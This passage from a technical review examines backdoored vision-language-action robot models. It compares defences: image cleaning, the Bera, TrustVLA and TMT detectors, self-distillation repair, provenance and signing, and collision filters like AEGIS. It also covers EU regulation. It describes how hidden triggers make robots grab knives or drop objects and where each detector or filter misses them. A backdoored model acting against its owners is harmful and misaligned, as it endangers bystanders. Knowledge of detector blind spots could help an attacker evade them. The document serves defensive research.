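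Fu, Guo and colleagues confirmed this with far more rollouts. Their ASR formula compares the defended robot only with itself, so a general loss of skill does not make the defence look more effective. Under strong compression or noise, the ASR was 100% on every suite for both BadVLA and INFUSE. On the long tasks, the noise also lowered the BadVLA model's success rate without the trigger from 94.0% to 85.0%.

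Chen and colleagues had similar results with their attack, which is hidden in rarely active neurons. Its targeted ASR was 91.6% after compression and 87.9% after noise, compared with 94.5% without either.

These triggers probably survive compression and filtering because they do not depend on fine detail. Compression that leaves a white cup recognisable will leave a red mug recognisable too. A filter strong enough to erase the mug would also erase the cup, unless the defender knew which of the two to remove.

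More elaborate methods degrade the image and then rebuild it. ZIP blurs the image and uses an image generator to restore it. SampDetox adds random noise and then removes it, which is meant to remove the trigger too. Li, Fu and colleagues included both in their robot tests, and also used DeDe to rebuild images after masking random parts. The table shows averages over the four tasks for DexGraspVLA, a model for robot hands.

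| Treatment | Success without trigger | Dangerous movement with trigger | Instructed task completed with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 93.3% | Not reported |
| ZIP | 66.7% | 63.3% | 15.8% |
| SampDetox | 73.3% | 65.8% | 12.5% |
| DeDe | 80.8% | 39.2% | 34.2% |

Rebuilding the image worked better than compressing it or adding noise, and DeDe prevented more than half of the dangerous movements. But all three treatments made the robot worse at its normal tasks. ZIP cut the success rate for pulling out a tissue from 76.7% to 36.7%, perhaps because blurring removes the soft edges the hand has to find.

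A defence can also block the attacker's movement without restoring the correct one. With ZIP, the robot made neither movement in about a fifth of the triggered attempts. That may be acceptable if the arm stops, but a robot holding a knife is still dangerous if it fails in some new way.

Cleaning the camera image cannot remove a trigger that lies elsewhere, such as a starting pose that the model reads from the joint sensors. The instruction needs its own defence. *AttackVLA* tested several defences against BackdoorVLA, whose trigger combines an object with a phrase. The attack's success rate on OpenVLA was 75.63% both with noise added to the image and with SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to the instruction. This was about the same as with no defence. Having a language model check each instruction for a trigger lowered the rate only to 54.67%. This check can catch an odd phrase, but an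 attacker can choose one that sounds like something the robot's owner would say.

### Why passing ordinary tests means little

Any user can test a robot on everyday tasks before relying on it. These tests can catch a model that performs poorly, but backdoor attacks are designed to produce models that perform well on such tasks. Both stages of BadVLA's training, for example, preserve normal performance, which is what the tests measure.

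A tester could hardly use the small differences that remain between the backdoored and clean models. Without the trigger, the model with the pixel-block backdoor scored only 1.7 percentage points below the clean model on the long LIBERO tasks. Detecting a gap that small with reasonable confidence would take roughly 2,000 rollouts of each model. The tester would also need the clean model for comparison, and on LIBERO-Spatial the backdoored model did slightly better.

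Attackers do not always preserve performance so well. Fu, Guo and colleagues put the BadVLA backdoor into a π0.5 model that controlled a physical arm. When the task was to move strawberries to a bowl, the clean model succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts and the backdoored one in only 17, even without the trigger. A developer with both models would notice the difference, but a customer who had only seen the backdoored one might blame the failures on the difficulty of the task. The gap was much smaller in a block-stacking task, where the clean model succeeded 30 times and the backdoored one 28.

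A tester might trigger the backdoor by accident, but a single failure would be easy to miss. Suppose the trigger is an object that appears in one test scene in 1,000. The chance of it appearing at least once in 500 rollouts is $1 - 0.999^{500}$, or about 39%. If the robot normally fails 5% of the time, those rollouts would also include about 25 ordinary failures, and nothing would distinguish the triggered failure from them.

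Testers could instead place unusual objects in the scene. To find the backdoors in the published attacks, they would have to guess that the trigger was a red mug, an upside-down cup, a dot in a particular corner of the image, a certain set of joint angles, or a red cup combined with an instruction to pick it up.

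## What can be detected with access to the model's internals?

Someone who runs a downloaded VLA on their own computer can record its activations while the robot works. Two detectors from 2026, TrustVLA (July) and TMT (October), use these recordings to detect when a trigger takes effect. Both learn what is normal from clean rollouts, and both detect nearly every rollout that contains BadVLA's trigger. They are less reliable against backdoors that leave the robot's movements looking normal, especially on tasks that are new to the detector.

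### Where the attention goes

In each layer of a vision encoder, every patch of the image draws information from the other patches, and attention is how much it draws from each one. Li, Fu and colleagues compared attention inside backdoored models with and without a trigger in view. In the early layers, attention looked much the same in both cases. In the later layers, when the trigger was in view, attention shifted away from the object the robot was meant to grasp and toward the trigger.

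Their own defence, Bera, uses this shift. For each image patch, it measures how far the embedding $b_j$ lies from the embeddings of clean images:

$$s_j = (b_j - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (b_j - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average clean embedding, and $\Sigma$ records how much clean embeddings vary in each direction, so a given distance counts for more in directions where they vary little. Bera selects the patches that are unusual by this measure and also receive a lot of attention in the later layers. It blanks them out, and a small decoder reconstructs those parts of the image.

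On OpenVLA, Bera cut the share of triggered attempts that ended in the attacker's dangerous movement from 93.3% to 5.0%, averaged over four tasks. The success rate without the trigger fell only from 82.5% to 80.0%. On DexGraspVLA, the robot completed its instructed task in 74.2% of triggered attempts with Bera, compared with 34.2% with DeDe. A red bottle cap trigger, which blended into the scene, was harder to remove than a checkerboard trigger.

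Bera does not check whether the patches it removes cause the robot's behaviour. TrustVLA, from an overlapping group of researchers, adds this check.

### How TrustVLA scores an image

The last step of a language model, its output head, converts activations into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. TrustVLA applies this head to every image token at every layer, although the model itself only needs it at the end. It takes the exponential of each score, which makes them all positive, and adds them up. Fu, Guo and colleagues call the sum $E$ the evidence. With $V$ entries in the vocabulary, the token's uncertainty is

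$$u = \frac{V}{E + 2V}.$$

$u$ is close to 0.5 when there is almost no evidence and approaches zero as the evidence grows. TrustVLA uses $u$ only to compare the network's present state with its usual one. $u$ is not the probability that the model is wrong.

In a clean scene, the uncertainty varies from patch to patch. Fu, Guo and colleagues found that the triggers of BadVLA and INFUSE (the backdoor built to survive fine-tuning) flatten this variation in the later layers. They suggest that a trigger adds the same component to all the image tokens, which multiplies the evidence everywhere. In an invented example, two patches with evidence of $V$ and $4V$ have uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.17. If the trigger multiplies the evidence by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.02, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.17 to 0.06.

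For OpenVLA, the detector combines five statistics:

- the average uncertainty
- the lowest uncertainty
- the highest evidence in any layer
- the average evidence in the later layers
- the spread of uncertainty across the image in the earliest layer

TrustVLA rescales each statistic by its normal range and adds the results into one score, $R$. The first four statistics overlap heavily because uncertainty falls whenever evidence rises. The score therefore responds mainly to unusually strong evidence, and only indirectly to the flattening that motivated it.

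To set the alarm threshold, the user records some clean rollouts in the robot's own surroundings and calculates

$$\tau = Q(R_{\text{clean}}) + \lambda \cdot \text{MAD}(R_{\text{clean}}).$$

$Q$ is a value that few clean scores exceed. MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much the clean scores vary, and $\lambda$ sets the safety margin. The threshold then stays fixed. Fu, Guo and colleagues used saved measurements from both attacks to check how many clean examples are needed to set it. The false alarm rate was 17.2% with five clean examples and 2.5% with 40. The score flagged every triggered example in both cases.

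### Finding and repairing the trigger

When an image scores above the threshold, TrustVLA looks for the part responsible for the high score. It picks eight image tokens whose attention in the later layers is high compared with their attention across all layers, and forms small candidate regions around them. Each region covers at most 16 of OpenVLA's 256 patches, about 6% of the image.

TrustVLA then masks each region in turn and recalculates $R$. If hiding the red mug brings the score back to normal and hiding the bowl does not, the mug is probably the trigger. Among the regions that restore a normal score, TrustVLA favors small ones that lower the score a lot. It fills in the chosen region to match its surroundings (inpainting) and gives the repaired image to the VLA. If no region restores a normal score, TrustVLA reports a danger instead of attempting a repair, so that the robot can stop.

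The masking test matters because ordinary task objects also attract attention. In a separate experiment with 200 triggered rollouts per suite, the robot completed 74.0% of its tasks when TrustVLA chose the region by attention alone and 88.4% with the full search. On LIBERO-Goal, however, the robot completed 74.0% with the full search and 87.0% when TrustVLA chose the region that lowered the score most.

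Monitoring a clean image adds 6 to 21 milliseconds to an OpenVLA query, which normally takes about 100 milliseconds. In triggered rollouts, the average added time rises to between 16 and 50 milliseconds, although the search ran on at most 7.5% of queries. If the search accounts for the whole increase, each search took roughly 0.4 seconds. A robot arm moving toward a person would have to wait for the result or keep moving without it.

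### What TrustVLA achieved

The main test used OpenVLA, with 500 rollouts for each figure in the table. Without a defence, the robot completed no tasks when either trigger was in view. The INFUSE models had already been fine-tuned on clean data.

| Suite, with TrustVLA | BadVLA, no trigger | BadVLA, trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.2% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
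| Object | 99.0% | 90.6% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| Goal | 97.8% | 88.6% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
| Long tasks | 92.8% | 84.0% | 92.4% | 86.6% |

Attack success rate here is the relative fall in the defended robot's success when the trigger appears. On average, TrustVLA reduced this rate from 100% to 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE. Unlike pruning, the repair preserved the robot's normal ability.

TrustVLA flagged 1,989 of 2,000 triggered BadVLA rollouts and all 2,000 for INFUSE, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for each attack. Most of the remaining task failures occurred because TrustVLA chose the wrong region. When Fu, Guo and colleagues gave it the location of BadVLA's trigger, average success with the trigger rose from 90.2% to 96.1%, close to the 97.0% achieved without the trigger.

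The results on π0.5 were good but less consistent. With BadVLA's trigger in view, the undefended robot completed less than 1% of its tasks in every LIBERO suite. With TrustVLA, it completed between 82.2% and 90.8% in three suites and 60.6% of the long tasks. On a physical arm, with a purple block as the trigger, TrustVLA raised the number of successes in 30 attempts from 1 to 15 for moving strawberries and from 1 to 24 for stacking blocks. With no trigger on the table, the same backdoored model succeeded 17 times at moving strawberries and 28 times at stacking blocks.

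Fu, Guo and colleagues limit their claim to compact visual triggers. If the trigger is a phrase in the instruction or a starting pose, TrustVLA has nothing in the image to remove. A colour filter over the whole picture is too large to inpaint. If the trigger is the red cup the robot has to pick up, erasing it makes the task impossible. In such cases the detector is supposed to stop the robot, but it can do so only if the trigger raises the score.

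### How TMT works

TMT also uses the model's internals, but it trains two small networks to recognise normal activity. One learns what normal input tokens look like, and the other predicts how the tokens change from one layer of the backbone to the next. TMT raises an alarm if either network's score passes its threshold. Both networks learn from rollouts of the suspect model without a trigger, so the user doesn't need a clean copy.

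The input part uses flow matching, the technique with which π0 generates actions. During training, *TMT* mixes the normal tokens $X$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$Z = (1-t)X + t\varepsilon,$$

and a network $f$ learns to predict the difference $\varepsilon - X$. Once the robot is at work, $f$ receives the tokens with no noise mixed in ($t = 0$). Since the noise averages zero and $f$ has no information about it, the best possible prediction is $-X$. The anomaly score measures how far the network's answer is from that:

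$$s = \frac{\lVert X + f(X, 0; c)\rVert^2}{Nd}.$$

There are $N$ tokens with $d$ numbers each, and $c$ is the average of the tokens from the previous query, which tells the network what the robot saw a moment earlier. Suppose a familiar token is (0.5, −0.2) and the network answers (−0.48, 0.21). The score is 0.00025. For an unfamiliar token (2.0, 1.5), it might answer (−1.2, −0.9), and the score would be 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

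The other part is for triggers that leave the input looking ordinary but change how the backbone processes it. If $H_\ell$ is the set of tokens at layer $\ell$, a second network tries to predict the change

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell},$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ puts the layers on a common scale. A large prediction error means that the backbone is treating the tokens in an unfamiliar way. TMT averages the errors of the worst-predicted tokens only, so that hundreds of ordinary ones do not drown out a small trigger.

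This layer part monitors a single pair of neighbouring layers. TMT selects the pair while the robot works on familiar tasks, the first time the input part flags a rollout and the prediction errors across the layers are also abnormal. It picks the pair with the largest excess error and monitors it from then on. The layer part therefore cannot protect the robot on new tasks until a trigger has appeared during a familiar task and the input part has caught it.

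### Results on new tasks

TMT was tested the same way as STRIP and the other older detectors. It learned from three long LIBERO tasks and then monitored seven new ones. Each cell again gives the share of triggered rollouts that set off an alarm, then the share of clean rollouts that did.

| Detector | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.57% | 83.43% / 8.57% | 73.6% / 0% |
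| TMT, input part only | 100% / 0.57% | 0.57% / 1.14% | 15.2% / 0% |
| TMT, layer part only | 100% / 0% | 83.43% / 7.43% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.57% | 18.0% / 50.86% | 0.4% / 0.4% |

Both detectors detected BadVLA easily, probably because the large shift in features that disables the robot also makes the trigger easy to spot for anyone with access to those features.

On new tasks, TMT's layer part made almost all the detections for GoBA and DropVLA, so these results depend on an earlier incident having revealed which layers to monitor. If a robot first encountered GoBA's trigger on a new task, only the input part would be ready, and it caught fewer than one in 100 such rollouts. On familiar tasks, the input part caught 95.4% of GoBA rollouts and every DropVLA rollout.

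A detector also has to raise the alarm before the attack does harm. Among the rollouts TMT caught, it flagged BadVLA at once, GoBA after an average of 0.28 queries, and DropVLA after an average of 5.68. The arm carries out a chunk of actions after each query, and DropVLA is meant to open the gripper almost immediately, so the robot may already have dropped a knife by the time the alarm sounds.

TrustVLA did badly against GoBA and DropVLA. With GoBA, it was more likely to stop a clean rollout than a triggered one. The comparison is not entirely fair, because TrustVLA was calibrated on only three tasks in the TMT tests, whereas it is meant to be calibrated on clean rollouts from the setting where the robot will work. But it improved little when it had clean rollouts of every task, catching 18.6% of GoBA rollouts and 10.0% of DropVLA rollouts, with false alarms in about 22% of clean ones. Its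 score was designed to detect the signs that BadVLA and INFUSE leave, and a robot that smoothly carries out a different task may not show them.

TMT's figures also need some caution because the paper calls the comparison post hoc, so the researchers may have chosen some details of the analysis after the experiments. They did find similar detection rates for GoBA on two other models in simulation. The rate was 87.67% on π0.5, with false alarms in 0% of clean rollouts, and 83.33% on VLA-Adapter, with false alarms in 0.67%.

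On a physical arm running π0.5, TMT learned from two pick-and-place tasks and then monitored two others. The trigger was an eggplant. In one demonstration, the robot had to put a carrot in a pot but picked up a knife instead when the eggplant was on the table. TMT detected every triggered rollout and raised no false alarms, while TrustVLA detected none of the triggered rollouts and raised false alarms in 8.33% of clean ones.

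In the physical arm test, a general novelty detector called RND matched TMT exactly, although in this study it used only the robot's own state. The test therefore does not show that a detector needs the model's internals. In simulation, RND caught only 0.57% of GoBA rollouts and raised false alarms in 37.43% of clean ones. The physical test may have been easier, for example because the attacker's task moved the arm to positions it never reached in normal tasks.

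### How many alarms would be real?

A detection rate of 83% sounds useful, but whether an alarm is believable also depends on how often triggers appear. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that contain a trigger, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose a robot's model has the GoBA backdoor and the trigger is on the table in one of every 1,000 rollouts. With TMT's figures for new tasks, the one rollout with the trigger produces an average of 0.83 true alarms and the 999 clean rollouts produce about 86 false alarms ($999 \times 0.0857$), so only about one alarm in 100 is real.

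Computer security has long had this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network where about 20 of a million daily log records came from intruders. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that the person in charge would soon learn to ignore all alarms if too many were false. A factory worker who has restarted a robot 86 times because of false alarms may well start ignoring them too.

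TMT did better when it had learned from clean rollouts of every task, catching 95.4% of GoBA rollouts and raising false alarms on 0.6% of clean ones. About one alarm in seven would then be real. At TMT's detection rate on new tasks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 1,200 clean rollouts for half the alarms to be real.

The published tests are too small to demonstrate a rate that low. TMT's percentages for DropVLA are consistent with a test of 250 clean rollouts, and zero false alarms in 250 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. TrustVLA's zero in 2,000 is much stronger evidence, but it is still compatible with a rate of 0.15%, at which false alarms would slightly outnumber real ones. A new kitchen or different lighting could raise either rate.

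Assuming one trigger in 1,000 rollouts probably overstates how often attacks occur, which makes the detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. Most models presumably have no backdoor, and every alarm in those models is false. How much false alarms matter depends on the response, since halting a production line is expensive, but repairing a harmless part of one image may take only a fraction of a second. TrustVLA also does not react to every odd patch. Fu, Guo and colleagues put a plain white or grey patch in the picture in 40 rollouts of one task, and the robot succeeded every time without an alarm.

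TrustVLA and TMT respond only while a trigger is acting, so a robot could work for a year without an alarm and still have a backdoor. *HalluProbe* (2026) raises this objection to a detector for vision-language models. That detector needs an input that contains the trigger, so it is less suited to judging an unknown model.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Both detectors are public, so an attacker can study them before training a backdoor. Fu, Guo and colleagues argue that evading TrustVLA would be difficult, because the attacker would have to make the network's internal activity look normal without weakening either the backdoor or the robot's ordinary performance. They trained two backdoors to do this and ran 50 triggered rollouts of each. TrustVLA detected all 100. But this was a small test on one LIBERO suite, and the same people designed both the attack and the defence.

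TrustVLA comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't settle the matter. If the repaired image gives features within a distance $\eta$ of the clean ones, and a change in the features changes the action by at most $L$ times as much, then

$$\lVert a_{\text{repaired}} - a_{\text{clean}} \rVert \le L\,\eta.$$

With $L = 2$ and $\eta = 0.1$ (invented values), the action could be off by at most 0.2. The proof assumes that triggered images always score above the threshold and that masking some small region restores a normal score. The guarantee would not apply to an attack that broke either assumption. The guarantee also covers only continuous outputs. OpenVLA chooses among bins, so a slight change can sometimes switch it to a different action.

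In November 2026, Syeda and Elmahallawy found that detectors could be much less effective against backdoors designed to evade them, although some still detected these backdoors in most settings. They did not test TrustVLA or TMT.

### Removing a backdoor once the trigger is known

An owner who has found a trigger may want to repair the model instead of monitoring it forever. *TMT* proposes to do this by self-distillation, in which the model (the student) learns from a frozen copy of itself (the teacher) that still contains the backdoor.

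The method needs two versions of the same scene, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher sees only the clean version, where it behaves well, and the system carries out its actions in both. This produces pairs of images from the same moment of the task that differ mainly in whether the trigger is there. The student then learns to respond to both images with the action the teacher chose for the clean one. If $o$ is the clean observation, $\tilde{o}$ the triggered one and $u$ the instruction, training minimises the average of

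$$\lVert \pi_{\text{student}}(o,u) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o,u)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_{\text{student}}(\tilde{o},u) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(o,u)\rVert^2.$$

The left-hand term preserves the robot's normal skills. The other one, which ordinary clean fine-tuning lacks, teaches the student to ignore the trigger.

The table shows the share of long LIBERO tasks the robot completed before and after this treatment.

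| Backdoor | Before, no trigger | Before, trigger | After, no trigger | After, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% | 0% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| GoBA | 95.0% | 0.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% | 0% | 94.4% | 95.5% |

After the treatment, the trigger had almost no effect, and normal performance hardly changed. But the owner must already know the trigger to build the paired scenes. The treatment therefore cannot clean a model that is only suspected of having a backdoor, and there is no reason to expect it to remove a second backdoor with a different trigger. The published results are preliminary and come from simulation, where software can run two matching scenes in step. With a physical arm, someone would have to set up the same scene twice and make sure the objects moved the same way both times.

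TrustVLA might supply the missing knowledge for visual triggers. When it repairs an image, it has a version with the trigger and a version without it, which is close to the kind of pair the student needs. Neither paper tries this combination.

Vision-language models, which answer in text, can be repaired without knowing the backdoor's trigger. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor takes over a small number of the directions in which fine-tuning changes a model's weights. To identify these directions, they fine-tuned the original pretrained weights on a small clean sample, which roughly shows how training without the backdoor would have changed them. They then removed the hijacked directions from the suspect model in one step. For a VLA, the method would need a copy of the weights from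 before the attack, so it could help a customer who distrusts a fine-tuning service but not one whose base model already had the backdoor.

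## What protects a user who cannot inspect the model?

TrustVLA and TMT need the model's activations, so a customer who receives only actions over a network can't use either. That customer depends partly on suppliers, who may keep records of where a model and its data came from and who have some legal duties. The customer can also limit the robot's movements with equipment outside the model.

### What dataset platforms check

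Provenance is the record of who made a dataset or model and what has happened to it since. For robot demonstrations, the record may be little more than an account name. Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3*, a collection for training VLAs, holds 50,622 episodes from 235 contributors, filed by contributor name. If one contributor turned out to be malicious, a developer could remove everything from that account and retrain, but could not detect the attack from the names alone.

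The compilers kept 791 of the 851 datasets they started with. The faults they describe include missing video files, incompatible data types, varying numbers of cameras and misaligned timestamps. These faults cause errors in training, whereas a well-made poisoned episode loads normally.

Some releases also get a human review. In *Releasing physical AI data & models with LeRobot and Hugging Face*, Palma, Bartnik and van Strien (2026) explain that when an organisation coordinates a release with the LeRobot team, the team reviews the repository structure, data format, descriptive cards and metadata. They also ask publishers to document how they collected the data and what they told the operators. This helps later users judge a dataset if the publisher is honest, but a dishonest publisher can put false information in the card.

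According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change. This can catch a known virus, but a poisoned demonstration contains only video, text and numbers, so the scanner has no malicious code to find.

Other tools check the content of the recordings. The *robotics quality leaderboard*, a third-party project on Hugging Face, checks for sudden jumps in speed, actions that do not match the robot's recorded state, and constant or repeated actions. The check for repeated actions might catch Bühler and Schutera's fixed-position poison, which also repeats a single camera frame.

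Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* release adds models that score how far the robot in a recording has progressed toward its assigned task. They might flag an episode in which the instruction mentions a box but the robot uses a bin. They would probably miss DropVLA's poison, which changes the recorded gripper commands but not the robot's movements in the video. Developers built these tools to find poor recordings, and how well the tools detect deliberate poisoning is unknown.

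A company could also have people review all the videos, since the community collection lasts 251.5 hours, or about six working weeks for one person. But in *SilentDrift*, human evaluators could not see the altered movements. Bühler and Schutera call for open-source robotics to prioritize provenance, and leave open how few poisoned episodes an auditor could still detect.

### What a signature proves

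A digital signature lets a user check that a model's files are those its publisher released. The publisher computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) announced a common format for this, OpenSSF Model Signing, in June. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the format since March 2025 for all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

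Signatures protect against someone who uploads an altered copy of a base model under a trusted name. They would also reveal the bits that FlipVLA flips if the user checked the files after the attacker had changed them. They do not protect against a dishonest publisher or training service, or an honest one that trained on poisoned demonstrations, because the backdoor is already in the files when the publisher signs them. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* likewise notes that signing an upload guarantees the file's origin but not its safety.

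A signature can also stop applying before the model reaches the robot. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this problem in language models that users run in quantized form, with the parameters stored less precisely to save memory. Quantization and fine-tuning both change the model's hashes, so the original signature cannot be used to verify the altered copy.

Some proposals would extend the record back to the training data. *Sentry* (2025) authenticates datasets as well as models, and a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, covers the path from training data to a model's output. A robot's owner could then learn whether a model was trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned, but the record wouldn't show that the other datasets were clean.

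A customer of an online service never receives the model's files, so cannot check their signature. The customer has to rely on the provider to check it and report the result honestly, which offers no protection if the provider planted the backdoor.

### Limits on speed, force and space

A robot's controller can cap the arm's speed, cut the power when a joint meets too much resistance, and keep the gripper inside a marked area. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy in a collision to a quarter. A laser scanner can stop the arm when a person comes close. If these safeguards work independently of the VLA, a trigger in the camera image cannot switch them off.

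Limits like these could stop a backdoor from swinging the arm at a bystander or sending it off the table. They would not stop the backdoor that Bühler and Schutera planted, because an arm that moves to a permitted position and stays there breaks no limit. A timer could at least alert the owner that the robot had stopped working.

The customer can also restrict instructions by replacing each one with the closest command on an approved list. This defence worked well against misspellings and should also remove a trigger word that is absent from the list, but nobody has reported testing it on a backdoored VLA. It cannot block a visual trigger, such as a red mug on the table.

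### A filter that overrides dangerous commands

A fixed boundary cannot protect a glass that is in a different place every day. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AEGIS, a filter between the VLA and the arm that adapts to the scene. A separate vision-language model names the object the robot is most likely to hit, a detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras measure its position. The filter then encloses the obstacle in one ellipsoid and the robot's hand in another.

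The filter uses a control barrier function, $h$, which here is a measure of the gap between the two ellipsoids. It is positive while they are apart and zero when they touch. At every step, the filter looks for the command $u$ closest to the VLA's own command $u_{\text{VLA}}$ that keeps the gap from closing too fast:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{VLA}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

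Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the gap changes, and $\alpha$ sets how strictly the filter limits the closing speed. The hand may approach quickly when the gap is large, but the permitted speed falls as the gap shrinks. When the gap is zero, the hand may not come any closer.

Hu and colleagues used $\alpha = 10$ per second and 20 commands per second. In an invented example, the hand is 5 cm from a glass and a backdoor makes the VLA command it to move at 30 cm/s straight toward the glass.

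| Time | Gap | Speed limit ($\alpha h$) | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5 cm | 50 cm/s | 30 cm/s |
| 0.05 s | 3.5 cm | 35 cm/s | 30 cm/s |
| 0.10 s | 2 cm | 20 cm/s | 20 cm/s |
| 0.15 s | 1 cm | 10 cm/s | 10 cm/s |
| 0.20 s | 0.5 cm | 5 cm/s | 5 cm/s |

The filter passes the command unchanged for two steps, then slows the hand so that the remaining gap halves at each step. It would do the same calculation if the VLA had no backdoor and had made a mistake.

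AEGIS restores a checked interface like those in a modular pipeline, because an engineer can see which obstacle it has selected and what position it has assigned to that obstacle. The filter also needs no access to the VLA's parameters or activations, so a customer can run it beside the robot while the model runs on someone else's computers.

### How well the filters work

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS with π0.5 on 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles placed near the target or in the arm's path. AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9% when the arm could move its hand but not rotate it, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it could do both. Task success also improved on average, because the robot knocked things over less often.

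AEGIS's mathematical guarantee that the hand will not hit the obstacle holds only if the system picks the right obstacle and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the hand and the obstacle. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception errors. The forearm, which AEGIS did not cover, also hit objects.

In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) extended AEGIS to the wrist and forearm and tracked obstacles as they moved. Collisions in simulation fell from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27%. A physical SO-101 arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The barrier calculation took about 2 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop processor, so it can run before every command.

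A filter that prevents collisions can also prevent the robot from finishing its task. With rotation allowed, AEGIS lowered success on the long tasks from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues found that the filter could push the arm into positions rare in the VLA's training data, from which the model failed to recover. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) identifies another cause, which is that choosing the nearest safe command at each step can hold the arm at the edge of an obstacle without taking it around. A backdoor that keeps pushing the arm toward the glass could therefore still stop the robot from working.

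When Agarwal's filter can find no command that satisfies its constraints, it carries out the VLA's original one. This may be tolerable in an experiment, but with a backdoored model the filter would pass on the attacker's command just when it had found no safe alternative. Stopping would usually be a better default.

Some newer filters depend on the model they are meant to restrain. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides its filter with the VLA's own attention, so a trigger that shifts this attention might disrupt both the robot and its filter. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier into the steps that generate the action. This method avoided collisions in 82.81% of episodes on the benchmark Hu and colleagues created, but a customer who receives only finished actions cannot add it.

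### What the filter lets through

Suppose the glass is still 5 cm away, but a trigger makes the robot reach for a knife on the other side of the table instead of the cup it was told to fetch. The hand moves away from the glass, so $\dot h$ is positive and the inequality holds at any speed. The filter passes the command on unchanged, and the robot picks up the knife without touching anything else.

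The filter would treat a successful GoBA or BackdoorVLA attack this way. In an example from Li, Zhao and colleagues, the trigger makes the robot pick up a bomb, and the filter's inequality does not distinguish this from picking up a cup. An owner could declare certain objects off limits, and the filter would then keep the hand away from them, but this would not work for dangerous objects the robot has to handle, such as knives in a kitchen.

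The filter could instead treat everything except the requested object as an obstacle. It would then have to work out for itself, from the instruction, which object the owner wants, and permit any other contact the task requires, such as opening a drawer. Hu and colleagues warn that a naive filter can block objects the robot needs. A filter that did all this correctly would be close to a second, modular robot system that checks the VLA.

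Other backdoors would pass for different reasons. SilentDrift moves the gripper a centimetre or two off target, which may bring it no closer to any obstacle. DropVLA opens the gripper, but the constraint in AEGIS covers only the hand's position and rotation. An engineer could add a rule that the gripper may open only above the destination, if the controller had the destination's location. In a warehouse, a barcode reader at the packing station could detect that the robot had picked up the wrong object.

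Neither Hu and colleagues nor Agarwal tested a backdoored model. The closest test was of An and colleagues' position filter, which missed most attacks with a small offset. There is plenty of other research on protecting actions. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 61 defences for robots and similar systems and found them concentrated on checking actions and monitoring robots at work. It also calls for end-to-end VLAs to have new interfaces that a security system can observe.

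### Legal duties on suppliers

No EU rule that applied to robot makers in December 2026 clearly required them to check for poisoned demonstrations. Several rules are relevant to the problem, and some take effect later.

| Rule | Dates | Bearing on poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Adopted June 2023, to apply from January 2027 | Indirect: protects safety-critical software and data |
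| AI requirements for machinery | Expected by August 2028 | Probably direct, but the Commission has yet to set them |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Adopted 2024, reporting from September 2026, most duties from December 2027 | Indirect: security of products, including their software |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Revised in 2025 | None specific to training data |

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers robots sold as machines. Point 1.1.9 of its Annex III, "protection against corruption", requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate changes. Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. A lawyer could argue that this includes poisoned demonstrations, because published research showing how the attack works makes it foreseeable.

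The technical standard for these two points, EN 50742, is narrower. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, it is meant to keep outsiders from disabling safety functions that the manufacturer has already identified, and does not cover new hazards. On most robots, those functions would be the speed limits, scanners and emergency stops, so the standard would protect the equipment that limits what a backdoored VLA can do, but might not require anyone to examine the VLA itself. Even perfect protection of a model's files after training would not remove a backdoor that was already there.

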